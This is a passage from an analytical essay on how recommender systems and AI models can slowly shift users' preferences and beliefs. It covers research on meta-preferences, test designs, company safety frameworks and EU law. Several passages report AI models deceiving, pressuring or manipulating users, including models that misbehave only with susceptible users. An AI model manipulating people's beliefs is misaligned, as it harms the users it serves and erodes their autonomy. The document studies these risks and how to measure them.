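Both path-specific objectives and safe shifts depend on knowing what a person would be like without the system's influence. Random recommendations are a poor stand-in for no recommendations, because if seven in ten uploads were about football, a random feed would be mostly football. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could see and take in everything available, but no such people exist. In their simulation, random items also moved users' tastes, in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. A chronological feed isn't neutral either, since it depends on whom people follow, and X's algorithm changed whom they followed.

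One way to avoid the question is to keep tastes from changing. Dean and Morgenstern model people as moving towards what they like, and show how a recommender can mix items so that the pulls nearly cancel out. If an item lies 30 degrees to one side of a user's tastes and has the same modest pull as before, it moves the user about 2 degrees by the paper's equations. An item 30 degrees to the other side then moves them back. The user likes both items a good deal, at roughly 0.87 and 0.85. The method needs varied enough items and an estimate of the user's initial tastes, but measuring those tastes can change them.

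In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object to path-specific objectives and safe shifts because people often want to change. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender could help him do so, but not if it penalised every departure from his present tastes. People also care how they change, and may welcome a taste they acquired by exploring but resent the same taste if somebody engineered it.

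Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell people how an item is likely to affect them and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. They concede that a system could get round this by first changing people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about what to prefer. They consider these more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby burger restaurant changes what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. It is an open question how hard it would be for a system to change meta-preferences.

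*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) turns meta-preferences into limits on what a system may do. It divides preferences into layers of immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. One limit caps the total conflict between these layers over time. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not prefer any alternative course that was readily available.

A fully converted fanatic could pass both tests, because his wants, goals, identity and values would all agree and he would be glad he had changed. The second test relies on the judgement of someone the system has already changed, and most of the Claude users who had adopted distorted beliefs expressed no regret. Kanwal and Tran also want changes in preferences to be grounded in evidence, bounded against manipulation and empowering, so these conditions would have to exclude the fanatic. Kanwal and Tran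 describe their mathematics as a starting point rather than a complete system.

Asking people in advance which changes they would accept, and storing their answers where the system cannot alter them, would be a reasonable defence against changes they can foresee. It would not address the combined effect of their choices on a population. If a million people each agreed to see more local news, together they might change the result of an election that affects everyone else.

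### Testing before and during release

A company can measure a system's influence by keeping a random group of users off it. This group would get a simpler feed, such as a chronological one, for years rather than weeks, and both groups would answer the same questions about their beliefs, mood and trust in others. Detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations takes about 17,000 people per group. Even if only 2 per cent of users answered, a comparison group of a million, or 0.1 per cent of a billion users, would be enough. However, the people who answered might be unrepresentative, and the company would have to give a million users a feed it considered worse.

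Comparing individuals also misses influence that passes between friends. Keeping whole towns off the system would capture more of that influence, but it would require a larger experiment. If answers from people in the same town had a correlation of only 0.01, and each town supplied 1,000 answers, the experiment would need about eleven times as many people.

In a *staged rollout*, a company releases a system to a small share of users and expands only if nothing goes wrong. This works well for faults that appear quickly, but the stages would have to be very long to detect slow influence. In the earlier example, a feed makes weekly pushes and 95 per cent of their effect survives each week, so a two-week stage would reveal about 10 per cent of the eventual effect. The experiment on X suggests that withdrawing the system might not undo the effect either.

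Tests for harmful manipulation cover conversations. Some measure how often a model deceives or pressures people when doing so would help it reach a goal. Others measure how much people's beliefs or decisions change compared with a control group. A developer needs both kinds, because a model can lie more often without becoming more persuasive, and a model that persuades by making a large number of claims might not use any forbidden technique.

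The choice of test users also matters. If a model misbehaved only with a susceptible 2 per cent of users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a test with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13 per cent chance of including none of them. Testers therefore have to look for vulnerable people or simulate them, but simulations don't reliably predict how real people change. Testers also learn little from one afternoon about how a model would affect someone who used it for a year.

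### What AI companies have promised

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if someone could use it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The definition covers change over many interactions, so it can include slow influence.

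OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk. The April 2025 revision dropped persuasion and kept biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Those measures could stop a campaign consultant or a foreign government, but they are less suited to an unintended fault in OpenAI's own product.

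OpenAI's 2025 criteria for tracking a risk require, among other things, that the harm be measurable and either instantaneous or irremediable. Slow influence is hard to measure, is not instantaneous, and may be reversible, so it could fall outside the criteria even if it were serious.

The two companies set these terms in 2025, and either can change them without anyone's permission. The terms also apply to advanced general models. A simple ranker that slightly influenced a billion people would not come near either company's thresholds, because the thresholds are based on a model's capabilities rather than how many people it reaches.

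### What European law requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

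A regulator does not have to prove that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. The Act's preamble also mentions harm that accumulates over time. But a feed of genuine posts may involve no deceptive technique, and it is unclear whether a technique that a system learned in training counts as purposeful. Proving that people would otherwise have decided differently is harder still. If a feed moved everyone by a tenth of a point a week, no individual could show that it had changed their vote.

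The Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories with the most powerful models must always assess, and specifically mentions influence over large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. The code comes closer than the other rules to addressing the danger of a planner. But the developer still chooses most of the tests, and a model can pass them before another company connects it to a feed, a memory and a target for return visits.

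The Digital Services Act covers the feed itself, and its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks of their services every year, and also before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover the design of recommender systems and any foreseeable harm to elections, public debate and mental well-being. The companies must then reduce the risks they find and pay for independent audits. These duties can address harm that appears only in aggregate, which a ban on individual acts of deception cannot. But the companies write the assessments themselves, and a company that has never measured its users' beliefs can truthfully report finding no change in them.

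Large platforms must also offer at least one version of each feed that does not use *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. This protects people who choose it from personalised steering, but the feed may still rank posts by general popularity, and their friends may keep the personalised version. A user who switches after several years also keeps the tastes and followed accounts that the personalised feed helped to shape.

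The same law lets approved researchers request data from these platforms to study systemic risks. With records of who saw what, they could look for slow changes in users that a company did not want to find. They could separate the feed's effects from other influences over the same period much more easily if the platform had kept a random group of users off the recommender, but the law does not explicitly require this.
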